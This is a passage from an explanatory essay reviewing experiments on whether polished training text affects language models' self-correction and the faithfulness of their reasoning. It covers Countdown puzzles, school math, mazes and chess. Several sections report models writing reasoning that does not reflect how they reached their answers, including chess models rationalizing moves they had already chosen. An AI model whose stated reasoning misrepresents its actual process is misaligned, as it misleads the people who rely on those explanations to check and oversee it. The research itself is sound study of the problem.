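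Not all recognizers clean up speech. *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that recognizers for Bengali, Hindi and Marathi often keep fillers, repeats and false starts. Some companies remove fillers on purpose. Deepgram's service strips "uh" and "um" by default to make transcripts easier to read, though customers can turn this off, according to its *Filler Words* documentation. OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide lists preserving filler words as one use of a written prompt. A missing "um" in a commercial transcript may therefore be the result of a product decision rather than something the model learned.

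### From recognizers to language models

The recognizers support the second link for systems that learn to turn speech into text. A recognizer learns p(X | S), the probability of the record given the speech, whereas a language model trained on the same record learns only p(X), the probability of the record itself. The language model's training data doesn't include the spoken "forty, no, sorry", so the model can't learn to leave those words out. It learns only that a sentence about the cost of a bridge gives the figure directly.

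New labels could restore the words Whisper leaves out because those words are still in the recording. But a label could make a language model write self-repairs only if the model had learned about them from other text, such as chat logs, and even then it would write new ones rather than recover the speaker's own.

The experiment with mixed transcripts is weak evidence that a small amount of unpolished text would have little effect on a language model. The recognizers had trouble because similar recordings came with transcripts in two styles, and nothing indicated which style to expect. A language model usually has plenty of clues. A GitHub thread looks nothing like Hansard, so the model can learn to write tentatively in one and confidently in the other. It is more useful to ask which style the model adopts when someone asks it to reason.

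Language models resemble the recognizers that use their own earlier output, and relying on that output can pull a system away from its evidence. When Mimura and Kawahara combined their best network with a language model trained on ten years of Diet records, the network's error rate rose from 7.8% to 9.1%, mainly because it inserted more text that wasn't in the record. They suspect that the language model made words with no basis in the audio more likely.

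Leaving out a self-repair is still not rationalization, because a transcript such as "The bridge cost £14 million" records what someone else said and doesn't explain how the recognizer worked out the words. Qwen3-ASR does drop fillers that it ranked highly earlier in its computation, but that makes its output incomplete and doesn't add a false explanation.

Whisper's invented names are a closer parallel. Transcripts often have a name in a certain place, so Whisper put a plausible one there though nothing in the audio supported it. A language model that has learned to give reasons before an answer could supply plausible ones in the same way. Such rationalized reasons are much harder to catch than a wrong name, which anyone who knows the speakers can spot.

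## Small models trained with and without mistakes in the data

Speech recognizers learn to leave self-repairs out of their transcripts, but this doesn't show that polished text makes a language model worse at correcting itself. Researchers have tested for that effect with number puzzles and school math, where they can control which mistakes appear in the training text. They train one small model on process traces, which include dead ends, and another on clean solutions, then count how many new problems each solves.

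These experiments measure how well models solve problems, not faithfulness, which other researchers have examined in maze and chess models. The results therefore help evaluate the second link, that models learn what the records show, but are of little help with the third.

### A Countdown puzzle written both ways

Several of the experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which a search program has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5.

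| Process trace | Clean solution |
|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10 | |
| 3 + 10 = 13, which misses | |
| 10 − 3 = 7, which misses | |
| Go back to 2, 3 and 5 | |
| 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6 | |
| 5 + 6 = 11, which misses | |
| 6 − 5 = 1, which misses | |
| Go back to 2, 3 and 5 | |
| 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5 | 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5 |
| 5 + 5 = 10, solved | 5 + 5 = 10, solved |

The program's first move already makes 10, but it leaves the 3 unused. The trace includes this failed move and the program's return to the starting numbers, both of which the clean solution omits.

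The trace lists every position the search program examined and omits only the program's rules for choosing which moves to try. No parliament could keep such a full record of Z, the thinking behind a speech. Deleting every line that did not lead to the answer leaves the clean solution, much as deleting "forty, no, sorry" leaves the sentence in Hansard.

### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two models on 500,000 Countdown puzzles with four starting numbers each. Both models had 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and were trained from scratch, so neither had read any other text. One learned from traces that the researchers generated with 12 search strategies, while the other learned only from optimal solutions. Both trained for the same number of training steps.

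The model trained on traces solved 51.27% of puzzles with new starting numbers, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. The gap was similar for targets that neither model had trained on. Yet only 57% of the traces reached the target, so the better model had trained on fewer solved puzzles, about 285,000 compared with 500,000.

The model trained on traces did slightly worse than the average of the search programs it learned from. Its task was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further by rewarding correct answers, which raised its accuracy by about six percentage points. They also tested it on 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve. It solved about 4% of them, so it had learned something more general than how to copy a particular search.

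Some of the gap, however, could come from extra attempts rather than from learning how to recover from a mistake. A model that writes out a search can test dozens of combinations in one answer, while a model that writes a clean solution gets a single attempt.

### The same comparison with equal computation

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, removed this advantage by letting the model trained on clean solutions make many separate attempts, until it had used as much computation as the other model. They counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. They made the clean solutions by cutting the failed branches out of the same traces, and used only the puzzles that the search program had solved. They tested both models on Countdown and on hard Sudoku boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

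| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved by the program that wrote the traces | 57% | 98% |
| Better training text at equal computation | Clean solutions | Process traces |
| Effect of a larger model, trained on traces | No improvement | Improvement |
| Effect of a larger model, trained on clean solutions | Improvement | Improvement |

In Countdown, the model trained on traces copied the program's search methods, including the inefficient ones. It was already close to the best that such copying could achieve, so making it larger did not help. The model trained on clean solutions had no search to copy and found more efficient strategies. Most of the puzzles it solved took fewer than ten attempts. The program was much more successful at Sudoku, so copying it helped there. Qin and colleagues also note that a Sudoku solution needs a much longer chain of decisions, which favors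 a model that can go back.

The traces could also be too wordy. When the researchers cut one step from each search path, the model had to work out that step without writing it down, and it then did about as well as the model trained on clean solutions. Training on a fuller record of the process is therefore not always better, and a model can do part of a search that its text does not show.

Reinforcement learning raised the Countdown model trained on traces to nearly 70% at its longest outputs, well above the 57% scored by the program it had copied. The model trained on clean solutions also improved, solving about two in five puzzles at the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped.

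Counting a puzzle as solved when any attempt is right assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt. This is easy in Countdown, where anyone can check the arithmetic. It is much harder when the question is whether a bridge was worth fourteen million pounds, so a model's ability to detect its own errors as it writes matters more there.

### School math with corrected errors

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, observed that people who notice an error while writing an article delete it, so web text should contain few errors followed immediately by a correction. They tested what happens when pretraining data includes such pairs.

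The researchers used school math problems generated by a program, with solutions that define and compute one quantity at a time. On these problems, models often make the mistake of starting on a quantity before working out the others it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes into the solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back". In a problem about a bridge, the solution might start to define the total cost, go back, and define the cost of the steel first. Like "forty, no, sorry, fourteen", this correction consists of a wrong start, a signal and a replacement.

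All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Solutions with mistakes are longer, so the models that trained on them saw fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on the hardest tests, which needed more operations than any problem in training.

| Chance of a mistake before each step | Trained on up to 15 operations, tested on 23 | Trained on up to 21 operations, tested on 32 |
|---|---|---|
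| None | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Accuracy rose with the number of mistakes in the training data, apart from one dip. The models did not simply learn to make mistakes. When the chance of an inserted mistake was 20%, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. At 50%, it went back two to four times.

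This is better evidence than Stream of Search that models learn a skill from corrections. The models wrote one solution each, and the one trained on mistakes did not get more training text. The evidence is also more artificial, because every mistake was of the same type and the marker always showed where it was. In many self-repairs in parliament, the speaker is only searching for a word, so a model would probably learn less from them.

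### Detecting an error and repairing it

The internal activity of the model trained only on clean solutions already contained information about many of its errors. A simple predictor using this activity could determine with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. When the model had just started computing a quantity too early, the predictor still detected the error about 60% of the time.

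The model trained on clean solutions showed signs of its errors but had no good way to act on them, so detection alone helped very little. When Ye and colleagues used the predictor to make the model retry any step that seemed wrong, accuracy on one of the hardest tests rose from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on corrections raised it to about 95%.

The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on clean solutions by adjusting a small number of added parameters on text with corrections. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and with the smallest adjustments it fell. Retraining all the parameters worked, but took about as much text as the original pretraining. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) found the same pattern in models that predict protein sequences. Pretraining with errors and corrections improved accuracy, while fine-tuned models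 gained almost nothing and never used the correction marker.

Developers may be able to supply the missing corrections without real mistakes. Ye and colleagues also made fake mistakes by copying the start of a later step into an earlier place and then going back, which requires no understanding of the problem. With a 10% chance of a fake mistake after each step, average accuracy across all the tests was 95.5%, compared with 91.8% for clean solutions. With a 50% chance, it fell to 74.6%. Real mistakes still helped at that rate, so the benefit depends on the kind of mistake, and a developer who adds hesitation to finished text could make a model worse.

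### Larger models and later fine-tuning

Attempts to teach self-correction to larger models, which have already been trained on a great deal of web text, have had mixed results. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted errors into chains of thought and trained models to correct them. The models learned to fix inserted errors reliably, but not the ones they made themselves.

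In *First Try Matters* (2025), researchers collected two chains of thought for each of 6,000 math problems, one that changed a wrong answer to a right one and one that only rechecked an answer that was already right. They trained models on mixes in which the share of problems with a correction ranged from 0 to 100%. The best and worst models differed in accuracy by only 1.7%.

A pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) helps explain such results. Models trained on verified corrections became better at predicting the text of a correction. But when they had to continue from a mistake on their own, they reached the right answer less often than a model without this training. Pretraining also rewards prediction, so a model could in principle train on many self-corrections and still fail to correct its own mistakes.

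*Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports a more positive result from fine-tuning models to recover from errors. On a set of competition problems, its model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, while the comparison model wrote them 60 and 29 times. The paper treats these phrases as evidence that the model monitors its reasoning, but this evidence is weak because a model can imitate the phrases without changing course. The gain in accuracy is more informative.

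All four studies added corrections late in training, so their results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning fails. The larger models may also already have been able to correct themselves, which would leave little to gain.

Uncorrected mistakes affect training differently. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on math solutions, some of which were replaced with completely flawed ones. Accuracy held up fairly well until about a quarter of the solutions were flawed, then declined steadily. Finnish parliamentary editors remove a speaker's own corrections but keep factual errors that nobody noticed. If these results carry over to such records, the editors are keeping the less useful kind of mistake.

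### How much correction ordinary text contains

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for self-correction in existing training text. They had a language model count four habits in 200,000 random documents from two collections of mathematical web pages: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Checking and backtracking were infrequent, even in text that developers had selected for teaching mathematics.

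Gandhi and colleagues began by comparing two models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were poor at Countdown puzzles at first. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of them and Llama about 30%. Qwen had checked its work and backtracked more often even before this training. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that already appear in a model's successful answers.

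To test this, the researchers sorted the mathematical documents into a set that showed the four habits and a set that mostly lacked them. A language model rewrote both sets in the same format of question, thought and answer. The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other and applied reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when trained on the first set but improved only a little when trained on the second.

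Both sets went through the same rewriting, so the new format cannot explain the difference. The documents may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of their mathematics, but another of their experiments makes that less of a concern. They fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers, and it then improved as much as it did after training on correct solutions. When they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%.

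A well-chosen supplement of 8.3 million tokens, tiny next to the trillions in a modern pretraining collection, could give Llama a habit it lacked. Developers have since acted on this idea. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes adding new material between pretraining and post-training. This material includes exercises in debugging and in working back from an answer to the original problem, as well as notes on common pitfalls and ways to verify a result. The report cites Gandhi and colleagues as part of the reason for adding it.

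### Self-correction without special data

Models trained on ordinary text can still show habits that are rare in it. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) tested 40 copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each copy a problem and reasoning with a planted error, added the word "Wait," and let the copy continue. One early copy wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

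Testing each copy of the model on six sets of problems gave 240 pairings of a copy with a set. The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. Because a single success was enough to count, these figures show that the models can recover from errors, but not that they do so reliably. A right answer also counted as a recovery even if the model never mentioned the error, so some models may have ignored the faulty reasoning.

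Recovery from planted errors became more common with more pretraining. For the models' own errors, the amount of pretraining correlated much more strongly with how often they pointed out an error than with their accuracy (0.75 versus 0.26 on a set of school math problems). The test was hard because it included only problems that every copy of the same size had failed. Still, the models were learning to point out errors before they could reliably correct them.

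The word "Wait," also made the models point out errors more often, though they sometimes recovered without it. When they pointed out an error, they were about as accurate as when the prompt stated that there was a mistake. The models therefore partly had the ability but did not always show it without a cue, much as Whisper left out fillers until researchers gave it a new label.

Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much self-correction in models trained on ordinary web text, and they did not identify which training documents led to it. Discussion threads, such as those on GitHub, are a plausible source.

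### How reinforcement learning amplifies rare reasoning

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, use a simple task to show how a rare kind of text can come to dominate a model's behavior. The model gets a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. This is called the parity problem because the product depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even.

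The training data contain short and long demonstrations of how to multiply a list of 1s and −1s. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, a short demonstration gives only the answer, −1. A long one gives the running product after each number: −1, −1, 1, −1. Long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each step requires only one multiplication. For a list of 50 numbers, learning to give the answer without these steps would take an impractical number of examples.

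Let p be the share of long demonstrations. After pretraining, the model writes a long, correct answer with probability p. Otherwise it writes a short answer, which is no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is then

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

If a quarter of the demonstrations are long, the accuracy is 62.5%. This applies when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, it does worse. A long answer always begins by repeating the first number in the list, and a short answer happens to match that number half the time, so the most likely first token is a copy of the first number. The model then has to stop or go on, with these probabilities:

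stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p)  continue: 2p/(1 + p)

When p is 0.25, the probability of stopping after one number is 0.6 and the probability of continuing is 0.4. The model picks the more likely option, so it always stops and is right half the time. Continuing is more likely only when p is above one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in experiments with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When a quarter of the demonstrations were long, a transformer was still guessing after more than ten million examples, although it could write out a correct long answer.

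Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within a few rounds. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and trains on the correct ones. All of its long answers survive this filter but only half of its short ones, so the share of long answers after each round is

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ/(1 + pₙ)

Each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones. If long answers start at a 25% share, they pass one third after one round, while a 1% share takes six rounds. A share of zero stays at zero. The starting share can be very small, as long as the model sometimes produces a long answer for the reward to act on.

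When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming accurate, so length alone is a poor sign that a model has learned to reason.

The researchers tried the same approach on Llama 3.2 3B with school math problems. They removed the reasoning from about 95% of the solutions, which closely resembles extreme editing, and fine-tuned the model on the result. It learned to give mostly short answers and was less accurate than a model trained on all the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. The model then kept improving, with answers unlike those in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers think it was drawing on its pretraining.

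The long demonstrations in these experiments contain no mistakes or corrections, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning can bring back worked steps that are rare in the data, but not that it can bring back self-correction. The evidence for self-correction is Llama's improvement after training on documents with more checking and backtracking.

### Whether polished text withholds the skill

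A model trained only on clean solutions can lack the ability to correct its errors, as Ye and colleagues' models did, and a little fine-tuning does not add it. But no large language model trains only on clean solutions, and web text contains enough self-correction that OLMo-2 learned some of it before any post-training. Reinforcement learning can then turn occasional self-correction into a regular habit. So for models trained on a broad collection of text, polishing makes self-correction rarer but does not prevent them from learning it.

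It is less clear how rare such reasoning can become in the data before reinforcement learning fails. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied a related question with artificial reasoning problems. Models could apply their reasoning to an unusual setting only if pretraining had included a small but sufficient number of examples from it. Adding an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, so rarity hurts performance even when a model can recover from it.

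The recovery also depends on answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking in Countdown because backtracking led to more correct sums. No program can check whether a committee was right to approve a bridge, so a model gets no comparable reward for noticing a weak argument or expressing the right amount of doubt. Any lasting harm that polished records do to models' skill is more likely to be in judgments of this kind, which none of these experiments tested.

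## Maze and chess models: whether training on real steps gives faithful reasoning

If polished text teaches models to rationalize, training them on the real steps behind each answer should make their reasoning more faithful. Leaving mistakes in the training text can make small models more accurate, but models can improve in accuracy without describing more faithfully how they got their answers. Experiments with mazes and chess come closer to testing faithfulness, and their results seem to conflict. Maze models did as well or better when trained on steps from unrelated mazes, which suggests that the content of the steps hardly matters. Chess models wrote reasoning that matched their moves better when they had trained on sequences of moves instead of single moves.

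### Valid traces and faithful traces

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between valid and faithful reasoning traces. A trace is valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the problem and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

Suppose a model has to add £9 million for a bridge's steel to £5 million for labor. It writes "9 + 5 = 14" and answers £14 million, so its trace is valid. But the trace is not faithful if the model remembered the total from a news report and would have given it whatever the trace said. Another model misreads the cost of the steel as £10 million, writes "10 + 5 = 15" and answers £15 million. Its trace is invalid but faithful, because the written mistake led to the wrong answer.

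A program can check validity by reading the trace. To check faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone edits the first model's nine to a ten and the model still answers fourteen million, it was not using the sum.

### How A* search solves a maze

The maze experiments use A* search, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. It works outwards from the start and gives each cell n that it reaches a score

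f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. In these mazes, h(n) is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls.

If the goal is three columns to the right and two rows up, the start has a score of 5. The cell to its right scores 1 + 4 = 5, and the cell to its left scores 1 + 6 = 7. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score next, so it tries the right cell before the left one. If walls force a detour, the scores along that route rise, and once they pass 7 the algorithm goes back to the cell on the left.

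*Beyond A\** (2024) turned runs of the A\* search algorithm into text that a model can learn from. Each line of the trace records one operation, such as adding a cell to the list of cells to explore, along with the cell's position and its two costs. The finished route comes after the trace. Like the Countdown traces, these include the dead ends, so they are true process traces.

### Real and swapped traces

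Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Some models learned from mazes without loops and others from grids with randomly placed walls. They also wrote a program that replays a trace and marks it invalid if, for example, it explores a wall or leads to a different route from the one the model gives.

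For comparison, they trained models on swapped traces. Each maze kept its own correct route, but the trace before the route came from a different maze. The table shows results for new mazes of the same type as those in training.

| Mazes | Text before the route in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | |
| No loops | Real trace | 79.9% | 97.7% |
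| No loops | Swapped trace | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Real trace | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 89.1% | 0% |

Even models trained only on real traces sometimes found a correct route after an invalid trace. This happened in 2.3% of solved mazes without loops and 18.9% of those with random walls. It became more common as mazes got harder. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 12.1% of correct routes followed an invalid trace on mazes of familiar difficulty, compared with 48.2% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

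More surprisingly, the swapped traces worked about as well as real ones on mazes without loops and much better on mazes with random walls. They also did better in a second run on random walls (86.8% to 64.9%). A trace about another maze cannot contain the reasons for the route, so the model must have found the route some other way.

The swapped-trace results show that a model of this size can find a correct route without a relevant trace. A valid trace followed by a correct route is therefore not enough to establish that the model used the trace. Models trained on real traces may still use them, since they may solve the mazes differently from the swapped-trace models, which learned to write irrelevant text.

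Editing a step in a real trace and letting the model continue would directly test whether its reasoning is faithful, but Valmeekam and colleagues report no such test. Their closest evidence is that in 8.2% of answers from the model trained on real traces of mazes without loops, the trace followed the rules of A* but the model then gave a different route from the one it had found. They call this a lack of faithfulness, though some cases may be copying errors.

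The consistency of the traces seems to have mattered more than their meaning in these models. As the researchers increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Speech recognizers had a similar problem when their training data mixed two styles of transcript without labeling the style.

Trace length was also a poor guide to how much work a maze needed. For the model trained on mazes without loops, length closely followed difficulty on mazes of that type (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not on mazes with random walls (0.02). Given 100 trivially easy grids with no maze, this model solved only five and often wrote extremely long traces, which a reader might have mistaken for work on a hard problem.

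### Reinforcement learning and a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the models reinforcement learning, which improved all of them. On mazes with random walls, the model trained on real traces solved 89.1% of mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the route, so it did not penalize worse traces. On mazes without loops, the traces stayed about 98% valid, so reinforcement learning does not always make traces less valid.

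The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model more than 20 times larger, on 50,000 mazes without loops, this time with traces in plain English. The table includes two unfamiliar types of maze.

| Text before the route in training | Same type as training | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Real trace | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped trace | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

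Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because swapped traces still raised accuracy far above the 1.3% the model scored before fine-tuning. But the model did at least as well with no trace, so the improvement probably came from learning the routes. The content of the traces did matter for this model, since real traces clearly beat swapped ones on both unfamiliar types, though in caves it did best without any trace. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have trained on maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format.

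### Swapped steps in school math

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the program-generated school math problems that Ye and colleagues had used to study corrections. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
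|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Steps from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Real steps, first 10% jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| Real steps, first 30% jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |

Here, training on swapped steps worked slightly worse than training on no steps. The model trained on swapped steps could answer nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. It could apparently do short calculations without writing them down, but had to write out real intermediate results for longer ones.

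Jumbling the words and numbers in the opening steps did surprisingly little harm. The models learned to write a jumbled block, so none of their traces were valid. Yet with 30% of the steps jumbled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model that gave only answers. The block still contained the right names and values, and the model may have relied on them even though no person could follow the trace as an argument.

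The model trained on real steps also produced invalid traces on harder problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by checking them against the problem. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the right total from the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues say that they measured validity, not faithfulness.

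Their experiments also support the second link, that models learn what the records show. The model computed only the quantities that the question required in 99.9% of its solutions to 15-operation problems when the training solutions did the same, but in 40.2% when the training solutions computed every quantity in the problem. A solution without unnecessary steps may therefore reflect only the editing of the training text, even if it looks like evidence of planning.

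When the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes went on to compute quantities that only the original question had needed. It had partly learned where solutions usually end, as well as how to work out what a question requires.

### Chess models trained on moves and lines

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model that was very poor at chess. They fine-tuned one copy mainly on single best moves from a chess engine and another mainly on the engine's best lines. A best line gives the next four to six moves by the two players, followed by an estimate of how much the position changes. Both training sets also included smaller amounts of other material, such as reasoning that another language model had written.

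Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on four tasks: suggesting a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five moves, and listing a piece's legal moves. In each task, they wrote out reasoning before answering.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a judge. It read the reasoning for 400 suggested moves and scored, from 1 to 10, how well the reasoning fitted the move. In one answer that scored 1, the chess model discussed moving its king and activating its rooks, then moved a pawn it had never mentioned. Two of the researchers also scored samples without knowing which model had written them. Their faithfulness scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43, so the judge was useful but imprecise.

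The quality score in the table averages faithfulness with two other ratings, for how effective and how efficient the reasoning was.

| | Trained on best moves | Trained on best lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves suggested | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves (0 is worst, 1 is best) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Right choice among five moves, two tasks averaged | 59% | 59.5% |
| Reasoning quality before reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 4.9 |
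| Reasoning quality after reinforcement learning | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The two models reached similar playing strength, though the best-move model was somewhat better at suggesting moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the best-move model's reasoning became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, while the best-line model's stayed largely faithful. They suggest that the best-move model had become good at choosing moves internally but remained poor at putting its reasons into words, so its reasoning may have rationalized a move it had "already decided". Training on lines may have taught the best-line model how a game develops after each move.

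The best-move model's reasoning also became more factual as it became less faithful. Legal moves rose from 48% to 83% of those it mentioned, so checking it for errors would have suggested that the reasoning was improving.

Playing well did not require unfaithful reasoning, however. A third model, trained on best moves and then on best lines, suggested slightly better moves than either of the others and had a quality score of 4.8 after reinforcement learning.

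Single best moves are like an official record that contains only the verdict, so this result is evidence for the third link, that such records make models' reasoning unfaithful. But a best line shows how the game should continue and leaves out all the moves the engine searched and rejected, so it doesn't record how the engine chose the move. It is closer to a clean solution with more steps shown than to a process trace.

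Dionisopoulos and colleagues did test something closer to a process trace. A program described the engine's search in words, including the moves the engine considered and why it dropped some. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on these descriptions played worse after reinforcement learning than one trained on ordinary written reasoning, and its quality score fell from 4.4 to 2.3. The descriptions reused a limited set of phrases, and in a test, a smaller model could soon predict most of the text almost perfectly without having to understand the position.

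The advantage of best lines is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the smaller experiments, quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 after training on best lines alone, and from 4.6 to 2.1 after training on best moves alone. The large difference appeared only with four times as much fine-tuning text and twice as many problems for reinforcement learning. All these experiments used the same starting model, so the effect may not hold for others.

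### Copying the style of reasoning

The chess results suggest that models can learn to write reasoning that fits their answers. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, asked how much a model gains from text that only imitates a reasoning model's style. They collected about 18,000 traces from DeepSeek's R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They also prompted GPT-4o, a model without that training, to write traces in the same style, using phrases such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "What if" and backtracking as much as possible.

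The researchers fine-tuned three models on each set and tested them on 500 competition math problems. They also tried imitation traces they had altered to end in wrong answers.

| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Imitation traces, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Imitation traces, right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
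| R1's own traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The imitation traces gave Llama 87% of the gain it got from R1's traces, Ministral 95% and Qwen 54%. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on copying a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o wrote "Wait" because the prompt asked for it, much as the script for Kyl and Graham had the senators interrupt and correct each other.

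But these traces contained more than style, because GPT-4o was also solving the problems and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer. Even the traces they later altered contained correct reasoning up to the final answer, and Lippmann and Yang state that they do not claim style alone improves reasoning. They did not include a set of GPT-4o solutions in its ordinary style, which would have helped separate the effect of style from that of correct reasoning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) argues that such comparisons must keep the same facts, operations and intermediate values when changing the wording, and presents evidence that content matters and length does not.

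The style study measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether the models' new reasoning was faithful. But it gives another reason to doubt that a model really changes its approach when it writes "Wait".

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and none of them tested whether changing the reasoning changed the answer.

| Study | Task | Starting model | What the researchers checked besides answers |
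|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Mazes | Mostly untrained, 380 million parameters | Whether the trace followed the rules of A* |
| Puduppully and colleagues | School math | Untrained, 124 million parameters | Whether the steps solved the given problem |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | Chess | Pretrained, 7 billion parameters | Whether the reasoning fitted the move |
| Lippmann and Yang | Math and science | Pretrained, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Length of the reasoning |

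The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The maze program checked a trace against the maze, while the chess judge compared the reasoning with the move. A low score from the judge is fairly good evidence of unfaithfulness, because reasoning that never mentions the chosen move is unlikely to have produced it. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that rationalizes, picking a move first and then writing a convincing case for it, would also score well. The best-line model's reasoning may therefore be faithful, or it may be better rationalization.

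How much the model needs to write down probably matters too. Swapped steps failed in school math once the calculations became long, but they worked in mazes, where the model may have been able to find its way as it wrote the route. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It applied causal tracing, which estimates how much an answer depends on the model's internal activity at each token, to models trained to write reasoning steps. When the models had to compare or sort items, their answers had no clear connection to particular tokens. When they had to combine two facts in sequence, their answers depended strongly on the steps, and a model trained without steps failed at this task.

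Pretraining could be another reason. Among the models trained from scratch on mazes without loops, those trained on swapped traces did about as well on mazes with long corridors as those trained on real ones (52.6% against 54.0%), while Qwen3-8B did 23 points worse with swapped traces than with real ones. But Qwen3-8B was also much larger and trained on fewer mazes, with traces in plain English. The experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

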